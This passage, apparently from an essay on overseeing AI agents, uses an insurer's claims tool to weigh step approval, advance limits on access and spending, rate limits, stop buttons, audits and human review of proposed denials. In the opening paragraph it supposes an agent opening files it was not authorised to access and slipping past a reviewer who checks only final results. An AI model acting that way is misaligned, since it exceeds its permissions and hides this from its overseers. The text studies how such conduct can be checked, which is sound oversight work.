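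Agents are harder to oversee because one task can contain dozens of actions. If an agent has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each of 50 independent steps, about 40% of its tasks will contain at least one. A person who spent 30 seconds approving each step would need 25 minutes per task, and would probably start approving steps without reading them. If she reviews only the final result, she may miss that the agent opened files it wasn't authorized to access.

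Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible when several agents interact, and suggest that such systems may need limits built in before anyone uses them. Envelopment, which sets limits in advance, is therefore the design that suits these systems best. An agent that handles claims might be allowed to read the claim file and order a repair estimate, but not to see other customers' records. The insurer also needs a limit on total spending, because a limit of £500 per payment does not stop an agent from making 100 payments.

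People can still approve the few actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as sending a denial letter. They can also audit the agent if its actions leave complete records, though one task may take an hour to examine. A stop button becomes less useful as the agent gets faster. An agent that takes one action a second will take 600 in the ten minutes before somebody responds to an alarm. If the software limits the agent to six actions a minute, that number falls to 60. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation makes sense only where the agent pauses for a decision, so the insurer has to choose those points in advance.

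### Whether to keep the reviewer

If the insurer measures its catch rate and finds that review adds errors, the obvious response is to remove the reviewer and spend her salary on something better. This would also end the false reassurance that Green objects to, since managers could no longer point to a person looking at every claim as proof that the process is safe.

One argument for keeping the reviewer is that no list of inputs covers every customer's circumstances. If a customer reports a leak six weeks late because she was in hospital, a reviewer can recognise that as a good reason even if the tool wasn't designed to consider hospital stays. Green accepts that such individual judgement has value and that following fixed rules can be unjust. But discretion also lets reviewers treat people unequally, as the American judges did. Fairness is a reason to keep a reviewer only if the insurer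 checks how her decisions affect different groups of customers.

Contestability, the customer's ability to challenge a decision, is a stronger reason for human involvement. A customer whose claim is refused needs someone who can consider new evidence, explain the refusal and reverse it. That person does not have to be the handler who first saw the claim, so the insurer could in principle automate first decisions and assign its staff to appeals. Green points out that this plan leaves customers to ask for help after the harm has happened, and that many people lack the knowledge or means to do so. A denial that no person has meaningfully reviewed may also give the customer additional rights under data protection law.

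The insurer's best compromise is probably to pay claims automatically when the tool recommends payment, within limits the insurer has set, and have a person review every proposed denial. Suppose the tool proposes 2,000 denials a month, of which 300 are wrong, and wrongly proposes paying another 200 claims. Spending ten minutes on each proposed denial would again take 333 hours a month. The handler would read the documents before seeing the recommendation and write her own reason for any denial.

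If she catches 60% of the wrong denials and wrongly overrules 2% of the correct ones, the monthly total falls from 540 wrong decisions to about 354, and the number of wrongly refused customers falls from 210 to 120. The insurer would have to confirm the 60% catch rate with planted errors before relying on it. It would also still pay about 234 claims that it does not owe. No handler would have read most of these, so the insurer would have to look for them in its audits.
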